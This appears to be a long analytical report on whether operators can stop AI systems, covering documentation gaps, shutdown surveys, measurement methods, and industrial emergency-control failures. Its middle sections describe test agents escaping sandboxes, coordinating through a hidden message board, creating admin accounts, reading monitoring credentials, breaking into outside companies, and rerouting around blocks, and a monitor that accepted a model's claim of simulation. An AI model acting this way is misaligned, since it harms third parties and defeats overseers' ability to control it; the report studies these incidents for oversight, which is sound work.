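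The company gives several reasons for its slow response. Early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. The model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the usual tests missed the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

The compiler fault is perhaps the most instructive for anyone who relies on records. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. Even an accurate inventory of every component might not have helped them foresee the problem, because they had misunderstood what one component was for.

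Repairs also took longer to reach some platforms than others. On September 12, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, that it saw no ongoing issues. According to its postmortem, a few requests on Google's cloud service went to the wrong servers until September 16, and the fix reached all of Amazon's service only by September 18. The misrouting affected under 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's service, and the log may have covered only Anthropic's own platform. But two weeks passed between the first fix and the last, and an emergency change that spread that slowly would be of little use.

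None of the three faults would obviously have prevented a full shutdown, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had lost track of a server. But they could have interfered with a partial shutdown. For example, if Anthropic had needed to shut down only the servers for long texts, it would have cut off users it believed were on other servers.

xAI had a procedure for reviewing changes to Grok's prompt, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented it. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining.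 In February 2025, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for an earlier incident, in which Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reports. The July incident suggests that this remedy is limited, because a published prompt file does not necessarily show what other code adds while the system is running. xAI attributed the July incident to an "upstream code path" (code that runs earlier in the process) that added deprecated instructions. According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI's own engineers had to experiment with the instructions to identify the lines responsible.

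In July, Grok also kept running for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, staff noticed the problem the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts followed. Some of the behaviour may therefore have come from Grok following its documented instructions, and xAI's account does not establish how much. A company explaining an embarrassing output also has a reason to attribute it to an "unauthorised change" or "outdated code" rather than to its own decision.

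These five faults show that mismatches occur at well-funded developers, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar faults went unpublished or how many deployments had none. Users could also see something odd in all five. But the analyst's copy of the refund assistant worked normally for months, so nobody had a reason to complain, and a company would probably never write a postmortem about a copy like that.

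### What operators believe about stopping their systems

Surveys have covered many more companies, but on a different question. The most alarming result is in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), for which the polling firm Opinion Matters questioned 900 senior technology leaders in October 2026, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. Only 6 percent said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and 58 percent said they had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies find these numbers worrying.

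Other surveys put the ability to act quickly much higher. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports a survey by Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a sample of 202 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from the identity software vendor Okta, covers heads of information security.

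| Sponsor | Task | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Revoke a rogue agent's access | 6% within an hour |
| ISACA | Halt an AI system after a security incident | 32% within an hour, 56% do not know |
| Cequence | Detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope | 32% within minutes by automatic means, 55% need hours and manual steps |
| Okta | Revoke an agent's access | 26% within minutes, 55% within hours, 5% cannot identify or stop a rogue agent |

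ISACA's figure for halting a system within an hour is five times Gravitee's. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because a figure of 6 percent from 900 randomly chosen respondents would be accurate to within about two points. Excluding the ISACA respondents who did not know, 73 percent (32 out of 44) believed that they could halt a system in that time.

The wording of the questions explains some of the difference. Halting a system may be easier than revoking its access, as it was with the refund assistant. But Okta also asked about access, and 26 percent of its respondents said they needed only minutes. Gravitee's release does not specify whether "revoke" means disabling one credential or removing the agent's access at every service. In the refund example, disabling one credential took two minutes, and removing access everywhere took another three hours.

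A change of wording may also explain the drop in another of Gravitee's results. In Gravitee's February 2026 release, 88 percent of firms said they had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the previous year. In October, 52 percent said they had had an incident. It seems more likely that the word "suspected" brought many doubtful cases into the February figure than that incidents became rarer.

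The "don't know" answers may be the best evidence on this question. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of ISACA's respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. Only 12 percent said theirs had one and tested it regularly. In the European part of the poll, 59 percent could not say how long a halt would take. Many of these people work in auditing or securing systems, so their uncertainty probably reflects a lack of evidence inside their companies, though it could also mean only that they had asked a colleague who didn't know.

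Cequence's survey comes closest to showing a mismatch, because it asked the same people about their confidence and their practice. The survey found that 94 percent of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33 percent limited agents to the minimum. So at least 61 percent were confident without having set this limit. Companies had also paused or abandoned 31 percent of their agent pilots, and Cequence Security says that many of these left behind working credentials, which still provide a way in and may well be missing from an inventory of current projects.

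Written policy seems an equally poor guide to practice. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, another seller of identity security, in which 99.7 percent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had a formal policy on what data agents could access. Yet 42 percent had no automatic way to remove that access when a session ended. Among employees, 76 percent admitted bypassing approval to use AI tools on work systems. An access register that relies on approvals cannot include the connections those employees made.

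*Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* (Woollacott) covers a survey that also asked respondents how they would contain an agent, and includes comments from the head of the security company Aembit. The most common answer, given by 49 percent, was to disable the agent's identity or revoke its tokens, and 42 percent would shut down the machine or environment it runs in, though a full stop requires both.

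### What it would take to measure the rate

Research on configuration drift has concentrated on detecting it. Abuzakuk and Crijns (2026), in *RIVA*, test software agents that look for drift in cloud systems. When some of the diagnostic tools gave false readings, a standard agent completed 27.3 percent of the tasks correctly and their system completed 50 percent. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) studies "skills", reusable instructions for agents that go out of date when a web address or software version changes. It includes 174 examples of drift that the researchers constructed from 49 skills, and another 107 examples from real software. The researchers assembled these examples to test a detector, so the proportions don't show how often skills drift in use.

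A study of how often systems differ from their documentation would first have to define the rate. For stopping a system, the most useful measure is the share of running components that the documents omit, |R − D| / |R|, where R is the set of running components and D is the set of documented ones. For the copies of the refund assistant, this is 4 out of 44, or 9 percent. Researchers should separately report the share of deployments with at least one omission, because a company that forgets even one copy can fail to stop its system.

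Researchers who sample deployments from companies' own inventories exclude the unlisted ones, which they most need to find. It would be better to start from cloud bills, expense claims and the keys that login services have issued.

Researchers would need about 385 randomly chosen deployments to estimate the share with an omission to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. In practice they would need more, because deployments at the same company tend to be similar. If they examined five at each company and the correlation between those five were 0.3, the sample would have to be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, or about 850 deployments at 170 companies. A sample of 30, the size of the AI Agent Index, would be far too small. Even if none of the 30 had an omission, the true share could be as high as 10 percent.

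At each company, the researchers would collect the documents first, so that nobody could revise them. They would then list what was running, using evidence that did not come from the people who wrote the documents. They would compare this list with the documents item by item, and repeat the process on an unannounced date.

Watching for changes in an agent's output is no substitute for checking the system itself. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of a financial research agent on the same 18 questions, with no change to its configuration. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria, and between one run and the next, 15 to 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or the reverse. A drop of ten criteria could therefore occur whether or not somebody had altered the system. Specialised tests can indicate which model a service is using, but they would not find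 a forgotten credential or a second copy of the same model.

The researchers would also miss some components, and they could estimate how many by comparing two independent sources. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the researchers find 40 copies of the refund assistant in cloud bills and 33 in network logs, with 30 of these in both. They would have found 43 copies, and the estimated total would be 40 × 33 / 30 = 44. The method assumes that a copy missing from one source is no more likely to be missing from the other. The analyst's copy breaks that assumption because it runs on an outside service that may appear in neither source, so the true number would tend to be higher than the estimate.

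Companies would also have to give the researchers access. Those with orderly records are the most likely to volunteer, which would make the measured rate too low. A regulator or an insurer could avoid this problem by choosing the companies itself and making access a condition of a licence or an insurance policy.

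## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that its models had also attacked outside companies during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of what they meant to run and what actually ran. OpenAI's account includes a timeline of its efforts to stop the agents, precise to the minute in places.

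### OpenAI's test environment, as intended and as it ran

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the intrusion, but an unreleased research model of similar scale did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes how the environment should have worked.

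| Part | As intended | As it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Test and training runs | Each has its own isolated container | Agents in separate runs leave messages for one another from May 12 |
| Software packages | An internal package service supplies them, so containers need not contact the internet | The service passes agents' requests on to the internet from May 26 |
| Web access | Only some runs have it, through a cache with central controls | On May 26, agents use the cache to publish a program of their own on Hugging Face |
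| Package service after a rebuild on July 6 | It blocks the routes that agents had used | Agents reach the internet through it again on July 8 |

Agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They could exchange messages without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the service, and that credential allowed agents to write there as well as fetch software. Sharing a credential makes an emergency stop easier, but it also connected runs that OpenAI believed were separate.

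The refund assistant's four unlisted copies came from forgetful or hurried employees, but at OpenAI the agents themselves added undocumented components to the running system. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Even an accurate inventory could therefore have gone out of date within hours.

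Estimates of the number of agents were wrong too. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident independently, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

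Some of the pressure on the agents came from a defect in the test. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that rarely gives up will try other methods when the intended one fails, and many of these agents searched online for the answers.

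### Thirty-two days from an alert to the last checkpoint

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since June 27 |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports unusual scanning. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that no stop is required | 0 |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the package service offline and revokes the agents' credentials | 8 |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | 10 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | 11 |
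| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | 19 |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives, and OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs | 22 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and blocks all new ExploitGym runs | 23 |
| July 23 | Staff report that all workloads of the research model's family have shut down | 26 |
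| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model, and its derivatives | 28 |
| July 29 | OpenAI has found another checkpoint of the same family, and shuts it down | 32 |

The June 27 alert worked as it should. Responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, which is largely what went wrong later. They had identified the right evaluation and had a good idea of its behaviour, but still advised against stopping it. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Perhaps they relied on the documented configuration, thought the environment was sealed, and so misjudged the danger.

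Even earlier, around May 26, an internal OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board on July 5 and 6 and did not grasp the significance of agents communicating. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI misjudged the signals and failed to pass information on, problems that a better inventory of models would not have fixed.

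A stop on June 27 would have prevented the intrusion only if it had lasted. OpenAI halted the evaluations in early July, after the agents' heavy use took the package service offline. Staff closed the routes they knew about, and on July 6 the rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. Those blocks showed only that the known routes were closed. The service held for 47 hours before agents got through using a different flaw, within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

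OpenAI also failed to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, both while it was happening and for seven days after it ended. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the incident, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on July 19 came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

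Responders took another 5 hours and 34 minutes, from 12:03 to 17:37, to act on the July 19 alert. Meanwhile, agents took control of the machine running their container and created a new administrator account. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but having them put a tool for stopping the agents within the agents' reach. If they had switched off the sensors, responders would have had to work without sensor data.

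Earlier agents had also left behind things that later ones could use. On July 13, agents stole a key from the package service and could use it to make themselves administrators. Six days later, agents in a separate run, based on a different model, found a copy of the key in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the first run would not have removed the copy. On July 9, agents had obtained access tokens valid for a year, so an operator waiting for tokens to expire, as in the refund example, would have had to wait until July 2027. OpenAI instead removed the package service from the research environment, which cut off every token holder, including any that staff did not know about. This could not remove the software that agents had installed on other companies' machines to receive further commands.

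The last failure was an incomplete inventory. According to OpenAI's report, all workloads of the research model's family "were reported shut down" on July 23. Staff then found another checkpoint, with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29, six days later and ten days after they began stopping ExploitGym runs. The stop on July 25 is also puzzling, because if every workload of the family had ended on July 23, nothing related to the model should have been left to stop, except perhaps derivatives that staff counted separately. The report does not explain this discrepancy, what the last checkpoint was doing, or why the search missed it. Its low traffic is a plausible reason it was missed, since people looking for active copies tend to begin with the busy ones.

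None of the harm that OpenAI describes came from that checkpoint. The intrusion was over by July 13, and earlier detection or a longer stop would have done far more to prevent it than a complete list of checkpoints. Similarly, in the refund example, most of the wrong payments went out before anyone ordered a stop. But OpenAI still missed a checkpoint on infrastructure it controlled, even though by July 23 it had mobilised the whole company, hired outside experts and knew exactly which model family it was looking for. A firm with fewer staff and a less urgent reason to look would probably do worse.

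### What OpenAI promised to change

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the breach when they introduced their bill in Congress, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*. OpenAI also responded with a plan, and several parts of it directly concern stopping a system.

OpenAI's measures include a tool to identify and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. Software will check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of finding any. If the teams on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert, and automated probes that regularly test whether controls work.

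The time limit would have changed the decision of June 27. Responders had confirmed the behaviour that day, so they could not have called the alert false, and the rule would have required them to pause. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that staff knew what to pause. The alert was about unusual use of accounts on the package service, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Until then, they could have followed the rule only by pausing everything that used the service.

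A tool that halts workloads by type depends on labels in the same way. If someone starts a checkpoint outside the usual system, or labels it as something else, a command to halt "all ExploitGym runs" will miss it. OpenAI does not say in its report whether the tool would have found the July 29 checkpoint.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim calls for some caution, because Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents with mixed results. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have missed the most serious case. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, and about 50 percent once researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts.

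When OpenAI published its plan on August 26, it had already extended the monitoring of reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The company-wide halting tool and the automatic shutdown for unanswered alerts were still in development, and the report contains no results from a trial of either. OpenAI's decisions to hold back work are better evidence of a change in practice. Axios reported that in late August it was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. These decisions show that OpenAI was willing to pause work even when that set back its own plans. They are weak evidence of whether the new tools work, because holding back a run that has not started is much easier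 than finding every copy of one that has.

### Tests that had internet access by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier in the Hugging Face incident, but in the cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, someone had left the way open. Those three companies were using environments run by Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI was also using an Irregular environment in a separate incident.

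| Developer | What its models did | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gained access to outside systems in four incidents | July 30 for three, later for the fourth |
| OpenAI | Attacked a real website that shared a name with the test's fictional target | By August 5 |
| Meta | Broke into one company and changed its internal systems | August 5 |
| Google | Broke into three companies | September, for a test in May |

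Anthropic has given the fullest account. Its tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that neither knew. The documented configuration was therefore wrong from the start, rather than made wrong by later changes.

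Estimates of how long the error lasted have grown. On July 30, Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April, which Casar counted as roughly three months undetected. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these included an incident from January. The misconfiguration had affected tests for about six months before Anthropic stopped them on July 23. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incident as severe.

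Nobody found the error by checking the environment. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The security systems of PyPI, a public library of Python software, did remove a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The first sign of the error was often in the models' own transcripts. In all four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and carried on. Anyone reading those transcripts in real time would have learned that the internet connection was open.

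Trying to open a single outside web page from the test machine would also have shown that it was connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change is a good one, because the new sentence still tells the model what to do if the environment has internet access by mistake.

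The Meta case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter, who blamed an error in setting up the test environment. Meta confirmed that its testing partner's mistake had given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular linked the breach to the same problem as the earlier ones. Google confirmed its case about four months after the test, which Willison (2026) notes Irregular had also run.

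Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions with its environments. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm blamed human oversight and argued that tests of hacking ability need internet access to be complete. Irregular has nonetheless cut off all internet access for the models it tests, and told Semafor that no open issues remain. The Record points out that Irregular's published findings did not give the total number of incidents.

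Four competing developers had the same kind of mismatch at about the same time because they had hired the same contractor. These cases mainly show how far one error can spread when several firms depend on one supplier and nobody checks its description of the system. They are not four independent pieces of evidence that such errors are common. A buyer of a commercial AI agent built on another company's model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

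The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) calls this a failure of authorisation, because the environment matched its description but the agents did things they had no permission to do. The case shows that knowing the configuration is not enough to keep agents within their permissions, but it is not evidence of how often records are wrong.

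### What Anthropic learned about telling a model to stop

Anthropic's later analysis gives some support to the claim that instructing a model is a weak way to stop it. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model read that message immediately before acting, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. When it had taken three more steps since reading the message, it stopped in 40 percent. Without the message, it never stopped. An instruction can therefore work, but its effect fades quickly as the model continues its task, so a person who sends one has to keep watching.

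Blocking individual actions had uneven results. Anthropic tested the classifier that screens actions in the "auto mode" of its coding product, Claude Code, against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifier would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of an internal research model's. When blocked in replays of the incidents, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way. Anthropic believes the blocks would eventually have stopped the model, but it ran only a few of these replays.

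In the January incident, by contrast, the model may have tried to stop and been unable to. According to Anthropic's summary, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems "after being unable to abort its task". Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others. If the summary is right, the harness had no working way for the model to give up, and the model went back to looking for a solution. Designers usually think of stopping a system as something people do to it. Adding a way for the system to end its own run seems easy and low-risk, as long as nobody relies on it.

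### Whether failures in research apply to commercial systems

One could reasonably object that these systems ran under unusual conditions, none of which apply to the refund assistant. Developers had removed the safeguards their products have, told the models to hack something, and in some cases set tasks with no solution. Anthropic adds that hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

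The developers have evidence for this view. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using its coding product's harness and system prompt cut its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions in that product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Anthropic reports that the hacking filters on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already understood. Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs, and Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

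If the results are right, a commercial agent is much less likely to attack another company, which is a good reason not to treat the Hugging Face breach as a forecast for ordinary deployments. But the results do not establish that operators know what they are running. OpenAI's staff overlooked a checkpoint for six days, and Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a network connection. Neither error was caused by missing safeguards. Production systems have had similar mismatches, including the misrouted requests at Anthropic and the old instructions that reappeared in Grok.

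The argument also depends on the safeguards running, and sometimes they aren't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic also flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such environments as false alarms. The 10 percent figure combines several kinds of fault and applies to training, so it isn't the missing rate of mismatches in deployed systems. But it comes from a systematic check of the whole set of environments, so it is better evidence than a list of accidents.

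Accidents are a poor guide to whether a system runs as documented, because a mismatch can do no damage for a long time. In its July review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found unauthorised access to real companies in six, about one in 23,500. A company that ran a few hundred tests with an open connection would most likely have seen no harm, and so had no reason to doubt its records. The same may be true of many commercial deployments, where agents have less reason to explore and an undocumented connection could stay unused until a fault or an attack causes it to be used.

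The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, compares the package service to email, Slack and shared documents in an ordinary office, and the separate test runs to people's personal agents. He thinks this combination has all the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next. Employers already let their agents read shared documents, and those documents can link agents that no diagram shows as connected.

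OpenAI's system was in some ways easier to stop than most businesses' systems. OpenAI owned the models and controlled the research machines, and no customer lost a service when the tests ended. The company with the refund assistant would have to weigh the disruption to its customers, ask suppliers for help and find copies on services it does not run. Commercial agents should need emergency stops less often than agents being tested for hacking, but those stops will probably be harder to carry out.

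## What do earlier failures of documented emergency controls show?

Stockbrokers, oil companies and nuclear operators relied on emergency controls and on written descriptions of complicated systems long before anyone deployed an AI agent. Official investigators have examined some of their failures in detail, including three that are relevant here: a trading firm's runaway orders in 2012, a device that failed to seal an oil well in 2010, and a nuclear plant that did not match its licensing documents in the 1990s.

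These cases support the conclusions that faults in rarely used equipment can stay hidden for years and that people who misunderstand the state of a system can make an emergency worse. Investigators did not find in any of the cases that a wrong record alone prevented a stop that would otherwise have worked. All three are well-known failures, so they don't show how common such problems are.

### Knight Capital's rollback

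Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main official account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

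The fault began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It was part of SMARS, the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the software, which removed Power Peg's automatic stop, and they did not retest the function. Power Peg stayed on the servers, and other software could still call it.

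In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

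When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Knight made over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

While the orders were going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then also ran Power Peg whenever a flagged order arrived. If the eight servers shared the flagged orders equally, the rollback raised the proportion of those orders that went wrong from one in eight to all. The SEC does not state what the staff believed, but removing the new code would have made sense if they thought it was causing the problem and the previous version was safe.

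The previous version had not caused this trouble earlier because the new programme had not started. A rollback restores old software but not the conditions it worked in. Suppose the refund assistant develops a fault and an engineer restores last month's harness, which sends amounts in pence. If the payment service has since switched to pounds, a £50 refund becomes £5,000. To roll back safely, an operator has to know which version each machine is running, what the earlier version will do with today's inputs, and whether it caused the fault.

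An operator who doesn't know these things should first cut the system off from whatever it can harm. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing which server had which code. This would have interrupted legitimate orders too, but staff could have looked for the cause without losing roughly $10 million a minute. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

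Knight also had warnings. From about 8:01 a.m., its software sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

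Better documents might not have prevented the loss. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete, and until July 2012 it omitted a trading desk that had recently made erroneous trades. But in its first compliance review, the firm had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Even a perfect list would not have prompted reviewers to ask what would happen if the router failed. The SEC's suggestion of a simple second check on the installation is more convincing, because that check would have compared the servers themselves with the plan.

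### Which faults mattered on the Deepwater Horizon?

A *blowout preventer* is a stack of large valves on the seabed through which a rig drills an oil well. Some of its valves, the pipe rams, close around the drill pipe, while the *blind shear ram* cuts through the pipe and seals the well. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, explosions on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and the preventer did not seal the well.

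The Chief Counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling published preliminary findings in February 2011, before laboratory tests on the preventer were complete. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) used the later test results and added tests of its own, so its account of the wiring deserves more weight.

One fault dated from December 2004, when the rig's owner, Transocean, converted one of the preventer's pipe rams into a test ram at the request of the oil company BP. A test ram helps crews test the other valves but cannot shut in a well. The preventer had external ports through which an underwater robot could pump fluid to close a ram directly. One port that should have led to a pipe ram led to the test ram instead, probably because of an oversight during the conversion.

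For two days the emergency teams thought they were trying to close a pipe ram, but because of a wrong connection they were operating the test ram. They discovered the mistake on May 3 and tried the pipe rams again on May 5, but this did not stop the oil. The crew had tested the robot function before lowering the preventer to the seabed and had not found the error.

The wiring faults were in the *deadman*, an automatic system meant to close the blind shear ram if the rig lost its power, communication and hydraulic links to the preventer. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each do this alone. The Chemical Safety Board found that faulty wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, leaving the pod useless. In the yellow pod, either of two electrical coils should have been able to open a valve, but faulty wiring made them work against each other.

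| Coils with power | Valve with correct wiring | Valve in the yellow pod |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Opens | Stays shut |
| One | Opens | Opens |
| Neither | Stays shut | Stays shut |

According to the Chemical Safety Board, another battery had probably run down and left one coil inactive. This cancelled out the wiring fault, so the other coil opened the valve and the ram began to close. If a technician had replaced the battery without finding that fault, neither pod would have worked. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem in 2025, when they removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper fault.

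The ram still failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, where the blades could not cut it completely. On this account, the faults had very different effects.

| Fault | Probable effect on the outcome |
|---|---|
| Port connected to the test ram | Wasted two days, but the pipe rams also failed after the correction |
| Dead battery in the blue pod | None, because the yellow pod worked |
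| Wiring in the yellow pod | None, because of the second dead battery |
| Buckled drill pipe | Prevented the seal |

The companies disputed parts of this. Transocean agreed that the deadman had closed the ram, but BP attributed the closure to a different automatic system, which a robot triggered on April 22. If BP is right, the deadman failed on the night of the explosion, and its faults could have mattered much more. Transocean also suggested that a software error had drained the blue pod's batteries only after the explosion, but the National Commission's legal team had received no evidence for this.

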